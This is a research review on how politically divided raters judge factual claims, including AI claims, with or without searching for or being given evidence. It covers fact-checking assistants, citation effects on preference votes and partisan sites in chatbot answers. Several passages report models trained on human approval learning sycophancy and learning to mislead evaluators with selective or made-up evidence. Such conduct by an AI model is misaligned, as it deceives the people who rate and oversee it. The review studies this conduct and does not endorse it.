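Leung and Urminsky expect broader search results to help less where people resist changing their minds, as they may on political topics. After the 2020 presidential election, the more Republican a state was, the more its people searched for "Trump won" or "Trump win" relative to the equivalent phrases about Biden (a correlation of 0.53 across states). Broader results could also spread misinformation. They would show more ordinary reporting to a rater who types "engineered famine", but might also show the conspiracy story to one who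 types only "famine".

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different changes in the partisan gap when raters who do no research are compared with raters using each of four procedures. In a free search, raters may look for evidence but need not show any. With a required link, they must submit one page. With a link on each side, they must submit one page that supports the claim and one that challenges it. In the fourth procedure, liberals read links that conservatives chose, and vice versa.

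| Procedure | Missing facts or too little thought | Honest reasoning from different beliefs | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free search | Narrower, but only among raters who bother to search | Slightly narrower, or wider if search terms lean | Wider, because raters look for support |
| Required link | Narrower, because everyone has to look | Much the same as a free search | No narrower, because raters link to pages that suit them |
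| A link on each side | Narrower | Clearly narrower, because raters have to look for opposing pages | Little change, because raters pick a weak page for the other side |
| Links chosen by opponents | Narrower, whoever chose them | Narrower, but slowly if raters distrust the sources | Little change, or wider if raters know who chose them |

Existing data are best suited to testing the requirement to submit a link. The Michigan searchers had to submit a link, and the partisan gap narrowed on the political articles from Facebook. This counts against the strongest version of motivated reasoning, in which people use any search to support their side. However, many workers dropped out, and the most partisan may have been among them. On the popular articles, where the gap did not change, motive or different beliefs may have mattered more.

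The most relevant evidence on free searches comes from experiments in which Aslett's team encouraged people to search but did not require it. Searching raised belief in false articles about as much when the article went against a person's politics as when it matched them. If motivation drove the errors, searching should have raised belief mainly in articles that matched. No known experiment has tested what requiring a link adds to a free search.

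No study has directly tested requiring a link for each side. The Michigan study instructed workers to look for both supporting and challenging evidence, but its form asked for only one link. The caffeine studies suggest that a second link could help raters whose searches are one-sided but honest. They cannot show whether partisans would look for the strongest opposing page or settle for a weak one.

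The Michigan review group is the closest test of links chosen by opponents, because its members normally saw pages picked by each political group. It had the highest cross-party correlation. But reviewers also saw their own side's links, so opponents' links alone might work less well. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) suggests that raters may resist a page if they know a political opponent chose it. A platform could reduce this risk by not telling raters who picked each link.

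Researchers could use the Michigan data to answer more of these questions, because searchers submitted their search terms as well as their links. They could check whether liberals and conservatives used different search terms for the same article. If the two groups used similar terms but linked to different pages, selective use of evidence would be a more likely cause than one-sided queries. If they linked to the same pages and still gave different ratings, the disagreement would have to come from how they interpreted the evidence, and requiring more searching would probably do little to resolve it.

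## The case that evidence helps people check AI claims

Most research on checking AI claims has tested giving raters evidence, usually found by an AI system, rather than requiring them to look it up. The developers who started supplying evidence wanted to make rating easier and more reliable, not to reduce partisan bias.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web. It searched Bing, followed links and copied extracts, then wrote an answer that cited them. Human raters chose between pairs of answers, and the team used their choices to train the system. With the references, raters could mostly check whether the extracts supported the answer instead of researching every claim themselves, which the team considered difficult and subjective. The team argues that this makes ratings more accurate. They also argue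 that it makes raters agree more, because it is easier to write clear instructions for checking support than for checking truth.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind system that made the rater's job easier still by quoting the relevant passage instead of pointing to a whole page. The software ensured that the quotation was word for word. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince them that all of the answer was true). Answers passed both tests for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. But on questions designed around common misconceptions, the system sometimes supported a false answer with a real quotation.

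Raters have less room for political opinion when they judge whether a quotation supports a sentence than when they judge whether the sentence is true. Supplied evidence could therefore plausibly reduce partisan bias, but neither team tested this. Supplying quotations also gives more influence to whatever chooses them. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training rewarded the model for picking references that raters would find convincing, even if they did not fairly reflect the evidence.

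### An AI assistant for fact-checking

The DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues is the most detailed test of whether supplied evidence helps people check AI claims. They trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to check a sentence in five steps, using demonstrations by people who had followed the same steps.

The assistant first splits the sentence into separate claims, here that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs. It then searches the web for evidence on each claim and selects word-for-word quotations, such as official advice that adults need 40 mg a day and a database entry giving 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries. Next it explains what the quotations imply for each claim and gives a verdict on each, followed by a verdict on the whole sentence.

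The team ran this process 50 times for each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that produced that verdict. If 33 runs remained and 20 of them produced "accurate", the final verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 61%. Confidence was a fairly good guide to how often the assistant was right.

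The same system could therefore give verdicts by itself, as an AI rater, or assist human raters. As an AI rater, it matched the reference labels on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. The 475 people who had no AI help were 75.1% accurate individually. Taking their majority verdict on each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6% (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%), still below the AI rater's accuracy.

The human majority was more accurate than the AI rater on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Jain and colleagues therefore used the human majority's verdicts on these sentences and the AI rater's on the rest. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts. They chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

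### Which parts of the AI's work helped

The next experiment tested whether the assistant could help people with sentences that were hard for the assistant itself. The team split its online workers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no AI help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output.

Showing raters the assistant's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly raised accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. Raters given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters without help. (A caption in the paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the more detailed results.) The table compares these groups with one that also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts.

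| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other two figures in its row. It shows over-reliance, which means following an AI system's wrong verdict when the rater would have done better alone. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters a great deal when it was right, but they lost most of that benefit by accepting its wrong verdicts. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. When raters saw the verdict alone, the drop in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

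Quotations leave raters to draw their own conclusions. They can also be useful when the assistant's verdict is wrong, since the assistant may have found the right page but misread it. The choice of quotations seems to have mattered too, because raters who saw only the search results did no better than those without help (68.7%). Showing raters one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate didn't help either.

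The improvement from quotations (p = 0.023) is uncertain because the team compared nine kinds of help with no help. Even if none of them worked, there would be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result that strong. The finding that quotations did no harm when the AI was wrong is also imprecise. Judging by the margins of error for the other groups, the true effect could be a loss of about 5 points.

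Paying people for accuracy did not stop them from relying too much on the AI. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%. But raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still repeated its mistakes. They may have thought, usually correctly, that trusting the AI was the best way to earn the bonus.

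Raters spent more time on each sentence with every kind of assistance than without it, and the most time when they saw only search results.

### From 89.3% to 91.3%, and the effect of practice

The team repeated the quotation condition with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. Individually, they were right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences, and their majority verdict was right on 84.5%. Combining those majority verdicts with the AI rater's verdicts on the other sentences gave overall accuracy of 91.3%, which was better than the AI rater alone or the earlier combination with unaided people.

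But the 91.3% and the 89.3% come from different rounds of the study. The team opened the later round to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the raters had already practised. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this could have contributed to the high score.

A third round suggests practice contributed a lot. By then, raters without AI help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the uncertain sentences they reached 74.1%, almost the same as the 75.1% the earlier group reached with quotations. Seeing quotations no longer made a significant difference. When the majority votes of practised raters were combined with the AI rater's verdicts, accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, reduced their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

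Experienced raters had probably learned to find the information that beginners got from the quotations. Some weaker raters may also have dropped out. Either way, a company that employs the same raters for months will probably benefit less from supplying evidence than one that recruits new people for each task.

The AI rater in the study made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on the 1,638 sentences where it was confident. No human saw those sentences under this arrangement, so even perfect raters could not have corrected them. After people with evidence had checked the uncertain sentences, the AI's confident mistakes made up roughly three-quarters of those that remained. If an AI rater had a consistent political lean, its 50 runs would tend to agree, so its confidence would be high.

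### Supplied evidence or a search of one's own

Even the raters without AI help could research online, so the DeepMind study compared giving raters evidence with letting them search for it themselves. It did not test whether searching is better than doing no research, and it measured accuracy rather than the partisan gap. Quotations may also help people check claims about vitamin C but not claims about immigration.

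Jain and colleagues found that supplied evidence helped both individuals and majorities, whereas the Michigan study's crowds matched the journalists best when raters searched on their own. But raters in the Michigan review group were given links in place of their own search, not in addition to it.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) divided 80 online workers into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 claims. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, trying to make them as hard to judge as possible. One group saw only the claims, with no evidence. The other four groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation of whether the claim was true, both, or two ChatGPT explanations arguing opposite sides.

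Passages raised accuracy from 59% to 73%, and explanations raised it to 74%. Explanations were also much quicker, at about one minute per claim compared with two and a half for passages. The difference between them appears when the results are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right, as it was for 78% of the claims:

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
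| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did much worse than chance. Adding the passages did not significantly improve accuracy in those cases, though with only 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. Showing explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance but also removed much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right, partly because ChatGPT could argue convincingly for false claims.

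This 14-point gain is the best evidence that people do better with supplied evidence than with none when an AI system is part of the process. But people wrote the experiment's claims from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia could settle them, so nobody could run into a data void. The claims were about subjects like Neptune's moons and the Bee Gees' tours.

### When a verdict is worth showing

The two studies suggest when to show an AI's conclusions and when to show only its evidence. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people were 8 points more accurate with explanations than with passages when the AI was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations produce more correct answers overall only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, since 19 / (8 + 19) is 0.70. The same calculation for the DeepMind results gives about 74%. The AI was right on only 60.5%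 of the sentences that the DeepMind team passed to people, so it makes sense that quotations alone worked best there.

Today's AI raters are often right far more than 74% of the time. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of claims and people respond to it as they did in Si's experiment. They would be right on about 84% of claims with explanations and 78% with passages. The company could be right on 95% by accepting the AI's verdicts without human raters, so the raters are useful here only if they catch the AI's mistakes. Passages help more with that, since people caught 54% of mistakes with them and 35% with explanations, although 54% is not much better than guessing.

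A newer experiment had more hopeful results about how people use evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone could open two documents that the AI had used. Depending on their group, they also saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or just the verdict and confidence score. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

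Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, people clicked on them only 10% to 28% of the time. Warren's team put the documents on the same screen as the task, which probably explains much of the difference. A platform that wants raters to read the evidence should therefore show it on the same screen as the task.

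Participants accepted 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation did not significantly change either figure, but fewer people opened all the documents when they had an explanation (55% and 57% in the two groups) than when they did not (83%). Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that familiar outlets would not sway anyone. Participants complained about this, and some judged credibility by whether a document contained statistics. Hiding the names could remove a reason for partisan raters to dismiss a page, but it would also remove a real clue to its quality. Every group had access to the documents, so we cannot tell how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them.

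### How AI raters compare with experts

The AI rater in the DeepMind study used a model that is now several generations old. Newer AI raters do very well at deciding whether a given source supports a claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), a human annotator identified 46 unsupported claims in answers from AI search. Google's Gemini 3 Flash missed none and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 missed one. Each raised false alarms on only three to five of the 55 supported claims. However, GPT-5.2 was stricter than a second annotator, flagging 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted.

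Results are also good for health research. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared labels from GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with expert labels on two sets of about 120 facts each. For each category, such as supported claims, an F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of facts in that category that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across categories. The model's macro F1 was 0.84 on one set and 0.87 on the other, where 1 is perfect, though the team used the same expert labels to choose its best set-up.

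Political news is harder to check. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI rater that used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and could search the web. On about 300 factual claims from chatbots' answers to political questions, the rater's macro F1 against the experts' final labels was only 0.69. It was good at confirming supported claims but often called a claim false when the experts had accepted it.

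The experts' labels may explain some of that shortfall. Their independent verdicts agreed only moderately (0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement). They mostly agreed on the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard, for example whether there was enough evidence to say that "most states" held a certain view of the UN Security Council. Their instructions were to accept a claim when the evidence was ambiguous, so a stricter AI rater would inevitably disagree with them. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI had rated false and the experts had rated true. They found that the AI was right or had identified a real ambiguity in 60% of cases. Forum AI, which built the AI rater, also ran this review.

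The experts agreed much more about whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72) than about whether its claims were true. They had a detailed flowchart for judging neutrality, which suggests that clear rules could also reduce disagreement about facts, particularly over words like "most" and "all", where a rater's politics could easily influence how strictly they judge the claim.

Experts working alone can do badly at checking AI claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check long AI-written research reports on topics the specialists had chosen. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed between about a quarter and about half of the errors,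 depending on how many sound claims they wrongly rejected.

### The work left for people

The specialists did much better when they judged disputes. In Huang and colleagues' system, an AI agent checks each claim and must submit evidence for a different label if it disagrees with the existing one. The specialist compares the two arguments and keeps the stronger one. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims several times.

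When the AI challenges a label with evidence rather than just a verdict, the expert has two arguments to compare, which should make it harder to simply defer to the AI. But the expert sees only claims on which the AI and the existing label disagree, so nobody checks the claims that both get wrong in the same way.

AI output still contains plenty to check. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), an October 2026 leaderboard showed that the newest models from four leading companies added unsupported material to between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries, even when given the source document. In September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed requiring a person to verify the citations and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

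As AI raters improve, they will probably settle more of the plain factual claims, leaving people to check those where the evidence conflicts or the wording is open to interpretation. Liberals and conservatives have the most room to disagree on such claims. The DeepMind results provide little evidence about whether quotations would help people check them, so a company should not assume that a method that worked on its general traffic will work on its political questions.

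People also have reason to check claims the AI is sure about. Among NewsBench answers that failed on neutrality and leaned clearly to one side, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left about 5 to 16 times as often as right, and Grok's leaned right about 4 times as often as left. Another AI judged how these answers presented an issue, so the results do not show that the models' factual verdicts are biased. A company could test for that bias by asking a politically balanced panel to judge a random sample of sentences on which the AI gave confident verdicts, with the quotations shown and the verdicts hidden. At the error rate in the DeepMind study, the sample would contain about eight mistakes per hundred sentences.

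## The case that sources supplied by AI can mislead raters

In crowd fact-checking, the publisher of a doubtful article has little control over the evidence that raters read. The Michigan software rejected links to the article's own site. But chatbots often cite sources in their answers, so a rater who reads only those sources may be checking a claim against evidence chosen by the same system that wrote it. DeepMind's assistant, which helped most when it showed quotations without verdicts, at least checked sentences that a different system had written.

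Training can make a chatbot's selection of sources worse. When a company trains a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers, its citations should improve if people choose the answer with sounder evidence, but Nakano and colleagues warned that if people choose the one that merely looks better sourced, the chatbot learns to look well sourced.

### Citations that do not support the claim

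Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025. Visitors to a public website typed any question they liked, read answers from two unnamed chatbots that could search the web, and voted for the one they preferred. The team then estimated how far different features of an answer went with winning:

log-odds that answer A beats answer B = strength of model A − strength of model B + β × (normalised difference in the feature)

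People tended to prefer longer answers (β = 0.334) and answers with more citations (β = 0.209), where a positive β means a preference for more of that feature.

To find out whether the content of the cited pages mattered, the team sampled about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request and downloaded those pages. They dropped conversations with pages they could not retrieve, which left 780 conversations and more than 20,000 pages. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims paired with the pages cited for them, and labelled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels.

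Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (β = 0.273 and 0.285). Between two otherwise equal answers, one with a one-unit lead in supporting citations would have a 57.1% chance of winning the vote, compared with 56.8% for the same lead in irrelevant citations. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Among the irrelevant citations, the team found pages on loosely related subjects and claims that went subtly beyond what the page said. Such mismatches are easy to miss even for someone who opens the link.

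Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational. Thorough answers probably contain more citations of every kind, and people may have been voting for the thoroughness. Labelling errors could also make the two figures look too similar, because if Gemini marked a supporting page as irrelevant, its effect on votes would be counted in the wrong category. People also voted for the answer they preferred, which may not be the one they judged more accurate.

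In an earlier experiment, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask GPT-4 ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The software added zero, one or five links after GPT-4 had written the answer, so the links could not have made the answer more thorough. Some people got the top Google results for the answer, and others got links left over from earlier participants' questions.

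People trusted answers with citations more, and one link raised trust as much as five did. Random links also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. To see where a link led, people had to hover over it, and they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links. When people checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no links. Checking therefore seems to cancel the trust that random links add, although the people who checked may already have been suspicious.

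Liberals were significantly more likely than conservatives to check the citations. The sample had only 59 conservatives, and participants asked their own questions, so this difference may not hold for raters. If it did, bad citations would mislead conservative raters more often and could create a partisan gap in ratings even on claims with no political content.

### Whether expert raters notice

Researchers seem to be harder to impress. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ran a similar voting site for questions about scientific literature. The 102 researchers who voted in its first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. The two studies used the same kind of model, so their coefficients are roughly comparable:

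| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |

The researchers penalised bad citations about as much as they rewarded good ones. But Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so the contradicting ones may account for some of the penalty.

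In August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, together with 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators from another dataset, ResearchQA. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper seven times and three others once each scores 1.36. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, although it has four citations instead of ten.

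Experts preferred answers like the second one. The table shows how the chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when an answer's lead over its rival grew by one standard deviation:

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatched citations | Not measured | −10.1 |

A mismatch here means that a citation number in the text has no entry in the reference list, or that a listed entry is never cited in the text. Raters can notice this without opening any source. The penalty shows that experts look at citations with some care, but they might still miss that a real paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

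In the original SciArena analysis, answers with more citations did slightly better. When Hou and colleagues reanalyzed largely the same votes and accounted for diversity, length and content, answers with more citations did worse. The same adjustments might also shrink, or even reverse, the apparent preference for more citations among Search Arena's users.

It is hard to tell whether the researchers' expertise or their task explains the difference. They knew their subjects, but their task was also easier in one respect, because both answers drew on the same 30 extracts from scholarly papers. Answers on Search Arena cited everything from government sites to TikTok. Some evidence suggests that the task matters. Within Search Arena, the number of citations mattered most when people asked for analysis and had no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance, perhaps because people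 can test instructions by trying them. Expertise alone is not enough either, since specialists did poorly in Huang's study. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving researchers and ordinary users both kinds of question.

Search Arena is probably the better guide for political claims, because the people rating them are usually not specialists, the sources vary widely in quality, and nobody can test a claim about immigration by trying it out.

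AI raters do not solve the problem if they cannot open the sources. Hou and colleagues altered the reference lists of ResearchQA answers and asked four open-weight models to choose between the answers again. Scrambling the words of the cited titles or changing the years made the models 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer the altered answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that links led to the wrong papers, lowered that preference by only 2 to 4 points. The models reacted much more to references that looked odd than to links that led to the wrong paper. The newer AI raters that did well at checking whether a source supports a claim could read the source.

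### Training that rewards convincing answers

Training on human approval can reward a model for agreeing with users even when they are wrong. An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), examined the human choices that companies use for this training. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and people sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with a mistaken user over a correct one.

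Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer to a reading question or a programming problem. The training made the models' answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with evidence it had picked selectively or made up.

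Those models are far out of date, but the problem has since appeared in a major product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered and agreed with users too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The later work on citations suggests how the same thing could happen with evidence. Suppose a chatbot has found only one page that supports its claim and can either stop there or add a loosely related page. If raters respond as Search Arena's users did, and if those coefficients reflect cause and effect, the loosely related page improves the answer's chances of being preferred almost as much as a second supporting page would, and it is much easier to find. Training would then encourage adding such pages. With raters like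 SciArena's researchers, the extra page would hurt the answer, and training would discourage it. The same training method could produce better or worse citations depending on who the raters are and how much care they take.

Recent chatbots show signs of this pattern. Forum AI, which produced NewsBench, said in May 2026 that answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). *Introducing NewsBench* reports that Forum AI's evaluation covered 12,542 answers from four chatbots. Training on approval is one possible explanation. Another is that harder questions call for more citations and also produce more errors. Whatever the cause, a rater who treats impressive citations as a sign of accuracy would make more mistakes on such answers.

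### Answers that lean towards the person asking

A chatbot can also adapt its answer to the reader's politics. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, describes an audit of 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the November 2026 midterms. Each person asked the same questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told which answers had used memory.

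Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale. That is small, but some answers changed a lot. For example, when a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked about the Senate race, the answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Such recommendations appeared in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

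The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in the sources that ChatGPT cited or in its tone. The lean in its answers seems to have come from what they emphasised. Opening the links would not reveal this, because every citation could be sound even if the answer left out what the user would rather not read. The results are preliminary and rely on AI judgments of the lean.

Paid raters usually all see the same text, so personalisation should not affect them. It matters when a company learns from the ratings users give in their own accounts. Democrats and Republicans would then rate different answers, each slightly closer to their own views. Their approval rates could match even if neither side would accept the other's version. A company has to show both sides identical answers to measure the partisan gap in ratings of AI claims.

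### Partisan sites in chatbot citations

Before the midterms, political groups and individuals set up sites that look like local news or neutral voter guides. NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with election questions connected to twelve such sites, six on the left and six on the right. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites. Only one answer identified a site it cited as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

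The figure ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but with 24 answers per chatbot, each has a margin of error of up to about 20 points. NewsGuard also chose questions that involved these sites, so the rate for ordinary election questions is probably lower. The company sells source ratings, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, though other tests have found the same thing.

*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a voter guide that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. ChatGPT cited the guide in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on established guides from nonprofit groups, but in the Post's second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well.

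Which side the cited sites favour depends on who publishes most. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers in NewsGuard's audit and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks were publishing much more often at the time. Because these sites hide their politics, raters in both parties may accept them. The partisan gap would then stay small while both sides made the same mistake. If the chatbot disclosed who ran a site, raters from the opposing party would probably become sceptical first, and the gap might widen even as the ratings became more accurate.

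### What opening the source can catch

Instead of trusting a chatbot's citations, raters can open the source, look at who publishes it and search for evidence that the chatbot did not supply. A case that NPR reported in October 2026 shows what each step adds. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT picked up a group of these sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

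Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes one test in which NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. NPR found that the Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann, but could not establish who ran the site.

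Suppose a rater has to judge ChatGPT's claim about the plan, and suppose that the linked article does describe McCann's plan in detail:

| What the rater does | What she learns | Reasonable verdict at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the answer | A local news site appears to back the claim | Accurate |
| Opens the article | McCann has a detailed plan, but the article does not compare it with anyone else's | Unsupported |
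| Looks at the rest of the site | Every story is about McCann, so the site is a poor judge of his rivals | Unsupported, and in need of another source |
| Looks up the other candidates' plans | Whether any of them is more detailed | Accurate or inaccurate, depending on what she finds |

A rater can catch the gap between "detailed" and "most detailed" just by opening the article and reading it closely. A less careful rater might see a long plan and accept the whole claim. Only the last step can show whether the claim is true. A rater's politics may affect how far she goes, since a Republican has more reason to doubt the claim and a Democrat may stop after the first step. A search requirement would make both continue.

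Even then, the search has to lead to independent sources. For each of the ten candidates these sites promote, a second site covers only that candidate and publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for them. A search for McCann's name and "affordability" could therefore turn up more of the same material. This is close to a data void, where a search term returns little reliable information. Searching for his opponents' plans would be safer, because the people running the network have no reason to describe those plans.

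A rater's own search is not always better than the chatbot's. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports that chatbots failed less often than search engines in a test by NPR and NewsGuard. Chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. The failure rates are not strictly comparable, because a chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or left it unchallenged, whereas a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page were false. Still, the test suggests that the pages a separate search finds may be no more reliable than the chatbot's sources, and that the main advantage of searching separately is independence from the system under review.

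The bigger obstacle is getting raters to open the sources at all. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked the links on fewer than one answer in ten. Paid raters would probably do better, but a majority vote makes a low rate of checking more harmful. If each of five raters had a 10% chance of opening a bad citation, at least one would open it 41% of the time, but three or more would open it less than 1% of the time. A rater who found the problem would nearly always be outvoted. A company could avoid this by having raters report bad citations separately and sending every report to a second reviewer, whatever the majority decided.

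Showing the cited pages beside the task, as Warren's team did, should also help. A company could adapt the Michigan rule against using an article as evidence for itself by requiring raters to link to a page that the chatbot has not cited. No known experiment has tested whether that rule would make raters more accurate or less partisan when they judge AI claims.

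## How politically divided raters judge AI claims

No known experiment has randomly assigned liberals and conservatives to judge AI claims with or without searching for evidence, or even with or without being given it. In the closest studies, politically divided people responded to an AI system's fact-checks, weighed its arguments about contested claims, or rated notes it had written. All of these people received evidence, and no study randomly assigned a group to search on their own.

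### AI fact-checks of political headlines

A chatbot's verdict on a headline is itself an AI claim. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to give such verdicts. One searched only left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and principles. Both rated headlines true, false or unverifiable and cited at least three sources, including a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible.

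In two studies, 705 American adults rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, asked a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot about each headline, and then rated the headline again. Everyone in the first study used both chatbots. In the second study, people chose one, and 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

Trust in a chatbot rose by about one point when it correctly confirmed a true headline and fell by about 0.8 points when it correctly rejected a false one. The chatbot's politics mostly made little difference, except in the first study, when a true headline went against a person's own politics. In that study's regression, for a headline four steps from the person's position on a seven-point scale, each additional step between the person and the chatbot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1 points.

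The chatbots moved both liberals and conservatives in the right direction but did not close the gap between them. The table measures this gap with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random rating from a liberal is higher than a random rating from a conservative, minus the chance that it is lower.

| True headlines | Before the chatbot | After a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| From fact-checking sites, first study | 0.15 | 0.16 |
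| From fact-checking sites, second study | 0.28 | 0.23 |
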